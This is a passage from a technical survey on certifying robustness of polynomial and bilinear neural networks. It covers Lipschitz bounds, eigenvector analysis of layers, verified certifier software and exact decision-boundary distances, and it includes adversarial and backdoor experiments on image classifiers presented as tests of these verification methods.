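For a single bilinear layer, the pairwise constants Lⱼ are easy to compute. If only the constant L of the whole output vector is available, Brau and colleagues divide the smallest margin by √2·L in the Euclidean norm; in the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is 2L. They also point out that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mislabels x, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every input within the certified radius.

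For example, the margin x₁² − x₂² equals 1 at the input (1, 0). Its gradient (2x₁, −2x₂) has length 2‖x‖, which is at most 2 on the unit ball, so the Lipschitz constant there is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. The label changes where |x₁| = |x₂|, and the nearest such points, (½, ½) and (½, −½), are 0.707 away. The margin falls at a constant rate of √2 on the straight path to either point, but the certified radius is based on the maximum rate of 2.

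A looser bound shrinks the certified radius in proportion. If a method gave a bound of 20 instead of 2 for this margin, the certified radius would be 0.05 instead of 0.5.

A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless we also know its Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes every margin and every constant ten times larger, so the certified radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on a photograph, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the certified radius around the same photograph is about 0.24.

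The weights alone give a margin threshold for each perturbation size ε. If an input's jth margin exceeds εLⱼ for every j, the input keeps its label under every perturbation of size up to ε that stays in the domain. No positive radius holds for every input, because any classifier that uses more than one label has inputs on the boundary between labels.

### Perturbations that leave the domain

The condition about the domain matters for polynomial networks. For example, with a single input x between −1 and 1, the margin 1.1 − x² has Lipschitz constant 2. At x = 1 the margin is 0.1, which gives a radius of 0.05. But at x = 1.05, which is outside the domain and so not covered by the formula, the margin is −0.0025 and the label has changed. Enlarging the domain to [−1.05, 1.05] raises the constant to 2.1 and reduces the radius to 0.0476, and the label does not change within that radius.

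For images, the natural domain is the cube of allowed pixel values. The certificate need not cover perturbations that leave this cube, because they do not produce images.

Networks without biases don't have this problem in the Euclidean norm. Let the domain be the ball whose radius is the length of x, and suppose a perturbed input x′ lies outside it. Shrinking x′ back onto the ball multiplies its margins by a positive number, so its label doesn't change. Shrinking also doesn't move x′ farther from x. A certificate that holds inside the ball therefore holds outside it too.

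This also means that we can always use the smallest ball that contains x. When the example network f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁) acts as a three-class classifier, the input (½, ½, 0) has a margin of 0.25 over each of the other two classes. The pairwise constant over the unit ball is √2, which gives a certified radius of 0.177. The input has length 0.707, and the constant over the ball of that radius is 1, which raises the certified radius to 0.25. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.354.

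### A limit set by the degree

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the certified radius of a network without biases cannot exceed ‖x‖/d, where d is the network's degree. If M is the largest absolute value of a margin on the unit sphere, the margin at x is at most M‖x‖ᵈ, and its Lipschitz constant over the origin-centered ball of radius ‖x‖ is dM‖x‖ᵈ⁻¹. The certified radius is the margin divided by this constant, so it is at most ‖x‖/d. This limits the radius to half the input's norm for a single bilinear layer and to about 3% of it for a stack of five, which has degree 32.

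For some margins, the certified radius is close to the true distance to a sign change. The polynomial that equals cos(dθ) at angle θ on the unit circle first changes sign at a distance of sin(π/(2d)) from the input (1, 0). For d = 2, this polynomial is x₁² − x₂². For d = 32, the true distance is 0.049 and the certified radius is 0.031. For other margins, the certified radius is much too small. The margin x₁³² has the same certified radius at (1, 0), but it never becomes negative and reaches zero only at a distance of 1.

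### Training with smaller norms

For a given margin, a smaller Lipschitz constant means a larger radius, so limiting the weights during training might make a network more robust. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three polynomial networks without activation functions. PN-4 and PN-10 are CCP networks of degrees 4 and 10, and PN-Conv has degree 4 and uses convolutions instead of the matrices Uᵢ.

The method limits the ℓ∞ operator norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. Training lasts 100 passes through the data, and the limit applies only after the first 50. From then on, at every tenth training step, the algorithm replaces each row whose sum is too large with the nearest row that meets the limit. This controls every factor in the product bound on the Lipschitz constant.

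They then attacked the test images in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, using the gradient to pick the direction that should increase the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. The table gives the accuracy of PN-4 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and includes two older training methods, one that penalizes large Jacobians and one that penalizes large weights.

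| Test images | Plain training | Norm limit | Jacobian penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.28% | 87.32% | 86.24% | 87.31% |
| FGSM, size 0.1 | 12.92% | 46.43% | 17.90% | 13.80% |
| PGD, size 0.1 | 5.64% | 49.58% | 12.23% | 5.01% |
| PGD, size 0.3 | 0.18% | 28.96% | 1.27% | 0.28% |

The norm limit greatly improves accuracy under attack without reducing accuracy on unchanged images. The other networks gain about as much on Fashion-MNIST. Under PGD of size 0.1, accuracy rises from 1.94% to 47.94% for PN-10 and from 9.37% to 46.63% for PN-Conv. The effect is smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where PN-Conv classifies about 65% of unchanged images correctly and its accuracy under PGD of size 0.3 rises from 0.41% to 11.71%.

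Zhu and colleagues also combined the limit with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by FGSM. For PN-10 on E-MNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, adding the limit raises accuracy under PGD attacks of size 0.1 only from 68.40% to 68.51%, but at size 0.3 it raises accuracy from 35.58% to 42.22%.

### Why accuracy under attack is not a certificate

A failed attack does not prove that no other perturbation would succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM of the same size, and after plain training it does. With the norm limit, however, accuracy in the table is higher under PGD (49.58%) than under FGSM (46.43%). PGD's twenty small steps therefore missed some perturbations that FGSM's single large step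 found, and robust accuracy at size 0.1 is at most 46.43%.

Zhu and colleagues present their Lipschitz bounds as a theoretical certificate of robustness, but their main experiments report accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy, which would give a lower limit on robust accuracy.

Their bound could not have certified much at these attack sizes. For a CCP network of degree k, the bound is k times the product of the matrix norms. If the inputs have entries between −1 and 1, no score can exceed that product in absolute value, so a margin is at most twice the product. The bound allows the margin to change by up to 2k times the product per unit of perturbation. The certified radius is the margin divided by this rate, so it is at most 1/k, which is 0.25 for PN-4 and 0.1 for PN-10. The bound therefore cannot certify any image against the attack of size 0.3 on either network, or against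 the attack of size 0.1 on PN-10. Tightening the norm limit during training doesn't help, because the norms cancel in the ratio. A tighter bound on the same networks might certify some of the images that survived the attacks, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Reading a layer from its eigenvectors

The matrices that give the pairwise constants also contain information about what a layer has learned. Pearce and colleagues choose a direction u in the output space, such as the score for one digit, and combine the slices of the bilinear tensor into a single symmetric matrix Q = Σₖ uₖBₖ. If Q has eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ, the output in that direction is

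uᵀf(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢᵀx)².

Each eigenvector acts as a pattern that the layer compares with the input. A match raises the score if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because the match is squared, an input and its negative have the same effect.

In classifiers with one bilinear layer trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Networks trained from different random starting points learned similar patterns, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 for the leading eigenvector. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

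The eigenvectors can also show signs of overfitting. In classifiers trained without regularization, some eigenvectors were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, fixed patterns that push many images towards a chosen wrong label. They collected leading eigenvectors as the rows of a matrix and used its pseudoinverse to find a mask that has inner product 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the others. Adding the eigenvector itself to an image would work poorly because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so it would raise several scores at once. Building the masks requires no training and no runs of the network.

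Even with a classifier trained on noisy images, a mask for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and it increased the share of images labelled as 3. A mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images also worked against a classifier trained without noise.

A successful mask gives an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, and the Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound. Both bounds can come from the same matrix. For the margin x₁² − x₂² at (1, 0), the largest absolute eigenvalue certifies a radius of 0.5. Moving along (0, 1), the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue, brings the margin to zero at a distance of 1. The true distance, 0.707, lies between the two.

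### Bounding what a simplified layer leaves out

Even if a few eigenvectors explain most of a layer, we may still want to know how wrong that simplified description can be. Pearce and colleagues suggest that measuring the weights an explanation leaves out could give provable limits on the layer's output. They do not develop the idea further, but the calculation is short for a bilinear layer without biases.

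Take one output direction and order the eigenvalues by absolute size. If we keep the first r and drop the rest, the error at x is the sum of the dropped terms λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)². The squares (vᵢᵀx)² add up to at most ‖x‖², so over a ball of radius R the error is at most

|λ_(r+1)| R².

The input R·v_(r+1) reaches this value, so the bound is exact. By the same argument, dropping these terms changes the Lipschitz constant by at most 2R|λ_(r+1)|.

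The error bound for dropping eigenvalues depends on the largest one dropped, in absolute value, and not on their sum. Suppose a margin has one eigenvalue of 1 and 500 others of size 0.05. Dropping all 500 changes the margin by at most 0.05 on the unit ball, because the squared components of an input along the eigenvectors sum to at most 1. Wherever the simplified margin is larger than 0.05 in absolute value, the full network therefore scores the same label higher.

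The bound is useful only when the eigenvalues shrink quickly. In the example network, the margin x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ has eigenvalues 0.707, 0 and −0.707. Keeping only the positive eigenvalue leaves an error of up to 0.707, which is as large as the margin can be.

High accuracy after simplification is weaker evidence than such a bound. Pearce and colleagues approximated features in transformers with bilinear layers, where a feature is a direction in a layer's output that tends to have a recognizable meaning. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true value on text where the feature was active. Such a correlation still allows large errors on unusual inputs, whereas the third-largest eigenvalue limits the error on all inputs in the ball.

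For all outputs together, the leftover weights form a tensor E, and the largest possible error over the ball is R²‖E‖. This is a tensor spectral norm, so computing it is NP-hard in general. There are two easy upper bounds, with E_flat the flattened tensor and ‖E‖_F its Frobenius norm:

‖E‖ ≤ ‖E_flat‖ ≤ ‖E‖_F.

The flattened bound suits a second decomposition that Pearce and colleagues describe for cases where no output direction stands out. They flatten the bilinear tensor into a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, the counterpart of an eigendecomposition for matrices that need not be symmetric. If we keep the first r terms, ‖E_flat‖ equals the next singular value, σ_(r+1), so the error in any output vector has norm at most σ_(r+1)R².

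Dropping the last two outputs of the example network, x₂x₃ and x₃x₁, causes a true error of at most 0.5 over the unit ball. Flattening gives a bound of 0.707, and the Frobenius norm gives 1. The gap between these two bounds can be much wider in larger layers. For the 500 dropped eigenvalues of size 0.05, the Frobenius norm is 1.12, more than 22 times the exact error.

In a deeper network, an error in one layer also affects the outputs of later layers. If simplifying the first layer changes its output by at most e, the output of a second bilinear layer changes by at most 2R₁‖B₂‖e, where R₁ bounds the norms of both the original and the simplified hidden vectors. Guaranteeing the accuracy of an explanation of a deep network therefore requires Lipschitz bounds for its later layers.

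Pearce and colleagues mention another obstacle, which is that deep networks have no obvious set of output directions to analyze. The researchers take the directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that they train on the layer's activations. The choice of directions then depends on data, even though the bound for each direction does not.

### Similarity between networks is an average

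Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use weights to compare two whole networks, rather than a layer and a simplified version of it. Their measure, tensor similarity, works like the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 if and only if one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's.

The norm behind it is closer to the Frobenius norm than to the spectral norm. They choose it so that the inner product of two networks equals the average inner product of their outputs on random inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. For a bilinear layer without biases, their formula gives

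average of ‖f(x)‖² = 2‖B‖_F² + Σₖ (tr Bₖ)²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example network the traces are zero and ‖B‖_F² is 3/2, so the average is 3. Tensor similarity thus needs no dataset, but it does assume an input distribution.

Two functions can be similar on average but differ greatly at one input. For example, take ‖x‖² and ‖x‖² − 2(vᵀx)², where x has 784 dimensions and v is a unit vector. At x = v, the outputs are 1 and −1. The functions' tensor similarity is still above 0.99999, because it averages over random inputs, which have only a small component along v.

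The same norm gives a worst-case guarantee if we apply it to the difference between the two networks without dividing by their sizes. By the formula above, the Frobenius norm of the difference is at most its root-mean-square output divided by √2. In this example, the bound on the unit ball is 2.45, and the true largest difference is 2.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute inner products one layer at a time, which avoids forming the huge tensor of a deep network. For polynomial networks, this makes it possible to compute Frobenius-type bounds at depths where nobody can compute the spectral norm. For two stacked copies of the example network, a recursion of this kind gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.45 over the unit ball. This is tighter than the bound of 4 from the product of matrix norms, but looser than the 1.41 from flattening each layer separately. All three bounds are well above the true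 constant of 0.770.

### Do bounds over a whole ball cover too much?

Whatever the method, a large constant computed from the weights alone may reflect behaviour that has no practical importance. Most images in a ball or cube of inputs look like static, and the most sensitive input may be nothing like the images a classifier will receive.

An experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gives this objection some support. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, and checked how well tensor similarity predicted the similarity of the outputs on those inputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. The network learned never to choose that position, so a large part of its weights did not affect the answer, but tensor similarity still depended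 on them.

However, a safety check often needs to find behaviour on unusual inputs. In another experiment, the same researchers planted a backdoor in a classifier of house numbers by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling all of these as 9. The classifier learned to respond to the diamond 96% of the time, while its accuracy on normal test images remained at 81%. Comparing outputs on normal images barely separated the networks before and after the change, scoring 0.09. Tensor similarity separated them more clearly, scoring 0.24, or 0.43 when applied only to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on stamped images scored 0.62, but this requires knowing what the trigger looks like.

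Whether the objection matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If they come from a camera and nobody has a reason to tamper with them, an average over realistic images is more informative than a bound over a cube. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can make rare ones likely. The masks confined to edge pixels, for example, use pixels that are almost always inactive in the data but that an attacker can switch on.

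We can sometimes shrink the domain without losing the guarantee, provided that the system enforces the restriction. If software sets the edge pixels to zero before the classifier sees an image, we can delete the corresponding columns of W and V and compute a smaller constant. In the example network, fixing x₃ at zero leaves only x₁x₂ and lowers the constant from 1.155 to 1. Zeros in the training data alone don't justify deleting the columns.

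### Errors in the program that computes the bound

A certificate also depends on the software that calculates it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three serious flaws in the code of an earlier certifier for ReLU networks.

One flaw was in the power iteration that estimates each layer's norm. At every step, the code divided a vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid division by zero. For layers with very small weights, this term made the estimated norm too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited the flaw by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to perturbations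 of size 1.58. They found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

The program also wrongly certified any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. Rounding errors could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights, making every prediction appear robust at every distance.

Power iteration approaches a matrix's operator norm from below, even when implemented correctly, so Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest one soon dominates the Frobenius norm. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the operator norm of the original matrix. For a 784 × 784 matrix, the bound is at most 11% too high after five steps and 0.2%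 after eleven.

This works equally well for the pairwise constants of a bilinear layer, which are multiples of the operator norm of B_c − Bⱼ. For the margin x₁² − x₂², five steps give a norm of 1.011 instead of 1, which lowers the certified radius at (1, 0) from 0.5 to 0.495.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. The program represents numbers as exact fractions and tracks the error whenever it rounds them. It computes the pairwise bounds once, then checks each output in about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

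They tested it on ReLU networks that had trained specifically for large certified radii, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm:

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Accuracy | Correct and certified | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

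On MNIST, the certifier proved that 95.74% of the predictions were robust, whether or not they were correct. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust, so the true figure is known to within 1.72 percentage points. Products of layer norms can evidently give useful certificates when the network is trained to suit them.

The Fashion-MNIST result cannot be compared with the accuracies Zhu and colleagues measured. A change of 0.1 in every pixel of a 28 × 28 image has a Euclidean length of 2.8, about eleven times the size Tobler and colleagues certified.

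Their program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The step that compares margins with bounds would also work for a polynomial network, but someone would have to prove new bounds for layers that multiply hidden values. The specification would also have to state the input domain, which isn't necessary for a ReLU network. For both kinds of network, the proof assumes the classifier calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed version rounds at every step, and this could still change the label of an input whose margin is close to the threshold.

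## What does checking one input at a time add?

A Lipschitz constant over a whole ball must hold for the most sensitive input in the ball, and most inputs may be far less sensitive. For example, suppose the inputs have 784 entries and the output is (vᵀx)², where v is a unit vector. The Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is 2, the slope at x = v. A random unit input typically has a component of only about 1/28 along v, so the slope there is about 0.07. Within a distance of 0.05 of that input, the slope is at most about 0.17, so the local constant is roughly 12 times smaller than the global one.

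The same effect appears in the example network f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁). At (½, ½, 0), class 1 leads by 0.25. The margin's Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is too large to prove that the prediction is stable within a distance of 0.2. The local constant over the ball of radius 0.2 around this point is 1.149, so the margin can drop by at most 0.230 and the prediction cannot change.

We can also find the smallest margin near the input directly, without using the slope. For the margin x₁³² at (1, 0), this extends the guaranteed distance from 1/32 to 1.

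However, the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the inputs we check. If a method verifies 963 of 1,000 test images, and future images come from the same source, the share of those it would verify is probably within about 1.2 percentage points of 96.3%. But a new image has no guarantee until someone runs the check on it. The check can take minutes, while Tobler and colleagues' certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output once it has computed its bounds from the weights.

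### A convex function below the margin

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built the first verifier for polynomial networks. It takes an image and a perturbation size ε, and checks whether any image with every pixel within ε of the original and between 0 and 1 gets a different label. These images form a box. For each rival class, the verifier checks whether the margin m is positive everywhere in the box. It starts with the highest-scoring rival and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

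For networks of degree two this is already the NP-hard problem of minimizing a quadratic over a cube. The verifier approaches it in five steps:

1. **Bound the second derivatives.** In a CCP network, each multiplication changes a hidden unit from y to (uᵀx + 1)y, where u is a vector of weights. If g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of y, the new Hessian is ugᵀ + guᵀ + (uᵀx + 1)H. The verifier replaces every number in this formula with an interval that covers its values over the whole box. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints.
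2. **Find one matrix that covers all the Hessians.** The result is an interval for each entry of the margin's Hessian. The verifier takes the midpoints of these intervals and subtracts from each diagonal entry the sum of the half-widths in its row. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is never above the smallest eigenvalue of any Hessian in the box.
3. **Construct a convex function below the margin.** If input i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, this function is m(x) + α Σᵢ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ). The added terms are never positive inside the box, so the function never exceeds m. They also raise every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 2α. The verifier sets α to half the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix from step 2, which is enough to make the function convex.
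4. **Compute two bounds on the smallest margin.** A downhill search on the convex function gives a lower bound. If it is positive, no image in the box changes the label in favour of this rival. A downhill search on m itself gives an upper bound. If that is zero or negative, the search has found a counterexample.
5. **Split the box.** If neither bound settles the question, the verifier cuts the box in half along its widest side and repeats step 4 on both halves. The value of α stays valid because the smaller boxes contain no new Hessians.

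The convex function resembles the one for the trust-region problem, but here the added term is zero only at the corners of the box, not on its whole surface. The two minima can therefore differ, so the method needs step 5.

In the example network, the margin over class 2 is x₁x₂ − x₂x₃, and its Hessian has eigenvalues √2, 0 and −√2 everywhere, so α is 0.707. Around (½, ½, 0) with ε = 0.2, the first two inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7 and the third from 0 to 0.2. The smallest margin in this box is 0.03. Applying intervals directly to the margin gives a lower bound of 0.09 − 0.14 = −0.05, which is too low to verify the box because it uses x₂ = 0.3 in the first product and x₂ = 0.7 in the second. The convex function has a minimum of 0.018, so it verifies the box without splitting. At ε = 0.24 the smallest margin is 0.005 and the convex bound is −0.031, but three cuts are enough to verify every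 piece.

Splitting helps much less on images. The largest gap between the margin and the convex function is α times the sum of the squared half-widths of the box. If the box has 784 equal sides, halving one shrinks this gap by about 0.1%. Ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 boxes, and the gap in each is only 1% smaller. So in practice, the first convex bound has to be nearly good enough by itself.

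For a colour image with 96 × 96 pixels, which has 27,648 inputs, the Hessian in that first bound has about 760 million entries. The verifier doesn't store this matrix, because power iteration only needs its product with a vector. Using the low-rank form of the network, the verifier can compute this product in a number of steps proportional to degree × inputs × hidden units.

Power iteration approaches the eigenvalue from below, so a strict proof would need a slightly larger α. The downhill search on the convex function also stops slightly above the true minimum. We can correct for this with a tangent plane at the stopping point, because a convex function lies above all its tangent planes and the minimum of a plane over a box is easy to compute.

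### Results on images

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the verifier on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 360 images from STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs. The table gives the percentage of images that each method proved to be correctly classified and robust. DeepT-Fast is an earlier method that tracks some of the dependence between hidden values, which plain intervals ignore. The upper limit is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the search found no counterexample.

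| Network and perturbation | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | Convex bound | Upper limit | Time per image (convex bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4, 0.015 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 50 s |
| MNIST, degree 4, 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 69 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2, 1/255 | 0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2, 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 89 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4, 1/255 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 275 s |
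| CIFAR-10, degree 4, 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 224 s |
| STL-10, degree 4, 1/255 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 41 min |

On MNIST at 0.015, the verifier left one of 1,000 images undecided. On CIFAR-10 with degree four at 2/255, it left 14% undecided, so the true share of robust images is between 16.5% and 30.5%. Interval arithmetic verified no images when applied directly to the margin. The convex bound uses the same arithmetic for the second derivatives, but errors there matter less because the convex function multiplies them by squared half-widths, which are tiny for small perturbations. This advantage disappears for large perturbations, where the interval bounds came closer to the true minimum than the convex bounds did for high degrees, but a simple attack usually finds a counterexample at those sizes anyway.

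For networks of degree two, the verifier was also compared with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can minimize non-convex quadratics exactly. On MNIST at ε = 0.00725, both methods verified 924 images and found counterexamples for 37, but the verifier took 1.8 seconds per image and Gurobi took 16.6. On CIFAR-10 at the smallest perturbation, the times were 1 second and 328 seconds, and on STL-10 Gurobi ran out of memory. Gurobi was more reliable at larger perturbations. On MNIST at 0.05, it decided every image, while the verifier reached its time limit on 12. Although the quadratic problem is NP-hard in the worst case, it was evidently easier than that for these trained networks.

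### Limits on degree, depth and input size

The interval errors in step 1 grow with every multiplication, so the method fails as the degree rises. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained fully connected polynomial networks on MNIST. They matched these to ReLU networks from a standard benchmark by using about as many parameters and setting the degree equal to the number of ReLU layers. They then compared their results with published results for β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ReLU networks.

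| Polynomial network | Verified | Upper limit | Matching ReLU network, verified | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 5, 30 hidden units | 24.7% | 81.1% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| Degree 5, 81 hidden units | 88.0% | 91.1% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Degree 8, 24 hidden units | 0.0% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Degree 8, 70 hidden units | 0.6% | 91.6% | 73.5% | 91.1% |

The upper limits are similar for both kinds of network, so the degree-eight networks may well be about as robust as their ReLU counterparts, although the verifier cannot prove it. At degree five, the verifier did better than β-CROWN in one comparison and much worse in the other.

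Deeper networks are harder to verify because stacking polynomial blocks multiplies their degrees. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive the Hessian of such a stack with the chain rule, so the method applies in principle, but they write that they are still far from verifying the best deep polynomial networks. Larger inputs also make verification harder. They trained the same degree-four architecture on STL-10 images at three resolutions. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the verifier proved 17.9% of the 32 × 32 images robust, against an upper limit of 18.0%. For the 96 × 96 images, it proved 4.8% robust, against an upper limit of 10.6%.

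### The exact distance to the decision boundary

Instead of fixing a perturbation size, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. For a polynomial network, the points where two classes have equal scores form a surface given by one polynomial equation, m(x) = 0. At the point x of a smooth surface that lies nearest to the input ξ, the line from ξ to x meets the surface at a right angle. This gives the equations

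x − ξ + λ∇m(x) = 0 and m(x) = 0,

where λ is an unknown number. With n inputs there are n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns.

The equations ignore the scores of all other classes, so at the nearest point x a third class might score higher than both the predicted class and the rival. Alexandr and colleagues prove that the smallest distance over all rivals is still correct. If a third class scores higher at x, it must have overtaken the predicted class somewhere on the line from ξ to x, so the surface where those two classes tie is closer to ξ than x is.

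In the example network, the margin over class 2 factors as x₂(x₁ − x₃), so it is zero on the planes x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₃. The nearest points to (½, ½, 0) on these planes are (½, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.5, and (¼, ½, ¼), at a distance of 0.354. By symmetry, class 3 gives the same distances. The exact radius is therefore 0.354, twice the radius that the Lipschitz constant over the unit ball certifies.

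Larger networks have many more perpendicular points, and a local search may find one that is not the nearest. Homotopy continuation finds all of them, apart from degenerate cases, by starting from an easier system of equations. For example, to solve x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, we can start from x³ − 1 = 0, whose three complex solutions we know. We gradually change this equation into the original and follow each solution as it moves. At each step, a tangent predicts the next position and Newton's method corrects it. The three paths end at 2 and 1 ± √3i. Multiplying the starting equation by a random complex number prevents, with probability one, the paths from colliding. For a network, we keep the nearest real endpoint.

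### Counting the candidates

The number of paths depends on the Euclidean distance degree, which is the number of complex solutions for a typical input. For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h units and the activation tᵈ, Alexandr and colleagues prove that with typical weights this degree is

d · [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)], where m is the smaller of n and h.

Squared units (d = 2) give 2m candidates, so the number grows only in proportion to the size of the layer. Cubic units give 3(2ᵐ − 1), which is 3,069 for ten hidden units, no matter how many pixels the input has, but about 3 × 10²³⁶ for a layer with 784 inputs and at least as many hidden units.

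We can see why quadratics are easier by working out a bilinear layer without biases. The margin is xᵀAx, so the first equation becomes (I + 2λA)x = ξ. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues aᵢ, this means xᵢ = ξᵢ/(1 + 2λaᵢ). Substituting into the second equation leaves a single unknown:

Σᵢ aᵢξᵢ² / (1 + 2λaᵢ)² = 0.

Clearing the denominators gives a polynomial in λ of degree 2r − 2, where r is the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues. This degree agrees with the general formula of Alexandr and colleagues for quadratic surfaces. An image with 784 pixels has at most 1,566 candidates, and finding the roots of an equation in one unknown is routine, so the exact Euclidean radius for such a layer can be computed at realistic sizes.

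Stacking layers removes this advantage. With s hidden layers that are all at least as wide as the input, the same formula applies with dˢ in place of d and n in place of m. Two layers of squared units with ten inputs give 118,096 candidates. Narrow hidden layers lower the count. For three inputs and two layers of squared units with widths 3 and 2, Alexandr and colleagues computed 36 candidates, compared with 52 for two wide layers.

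Most of these solutions are complex and do not correspond to actual inputs. For random shallow networks of infinite width, the expected number of real solutions grows at most like d^(n/2), whereas the total grows like dⁿ. Homotopy continuation still has to follow every path, because nobody knows in advance which ones will end at real points.

They also counted solutions for a simplified attention module, called lightning self-attention, which omits the usual exponential and is a cubic polynomial in its inputs. With random weights and up to ten inputs, there were always fewer solutions than for a general cubic. With ten inputs, the count ranged from 7 to 1,155, depending on the module's dimensions and rank, compared with 3,069 for a general cubic. This suggests that the structure of attention makes exact verification easier, but practical language models have far more than ten inputs, and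 these experiments did not certify any predictions.

The networks they verified were also small, with eight inputs, one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units, two classes and activations of degree two or three. Verifying each input took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with degree-two activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with degree-three activations. To test whether the program could miss a counterexample, they trained the networks to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of the allowed ball around each of 80 inputs. The program classified all 80 inputs as not robust.

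Such tests are important because losing a single path can make the certificate false. If that path leads to the nearest point, the computed radius is too large. Alexandr and colleagues report that valid solutions disappeared in the attention experiments when they followed as many paths as a general cubic needs, because most of the paths ran off to infinity. For those experiments they switched to a technique that starts from one known solution and finds others by varying the weights and the input in loops, though its usual stopping rule is a heuristic.

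They also propose training networks so that verifying them takes little computation. On a toy problem with two inputs, they added a penalty that pushed the decision boundary from a hyperbola towards two straight lines, which reduced the count from 4 to 2.

### Guaranteed ranges for encrypted networks

Some applications need a guarantee that covers every allowed input in advance, because they cannot check each input as it arrives. In encrypted computation, for example, the server never sees the unencrypted input. The polynomials that replace the activations are accurate only on a limited interval and grow quickly outside it. A single hidden-layer value outside its interval can ruin the output, and nobody notices until the user decrypts it.

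Designers usually choose the intervals by running the network on sample data. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) show in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that this is unsafe. They chose intervals for a digit classifier from MNIST images and then ran it on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Of the unmodified USPS images, 5.18% pushed some hidden value out of its interval. For one CIFAR-10 network, no unmodified image in a separate test set did so, but 46.7% of them could be made to with small rotations and slight pixel noise.

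Their alternative constructs the polynomial network one layer at a time:

1. Compute an interval for every hidden value that is valid for all allowed inputs.
2. Fit a polynomial to the activation on that interval and bound its largest error, e.
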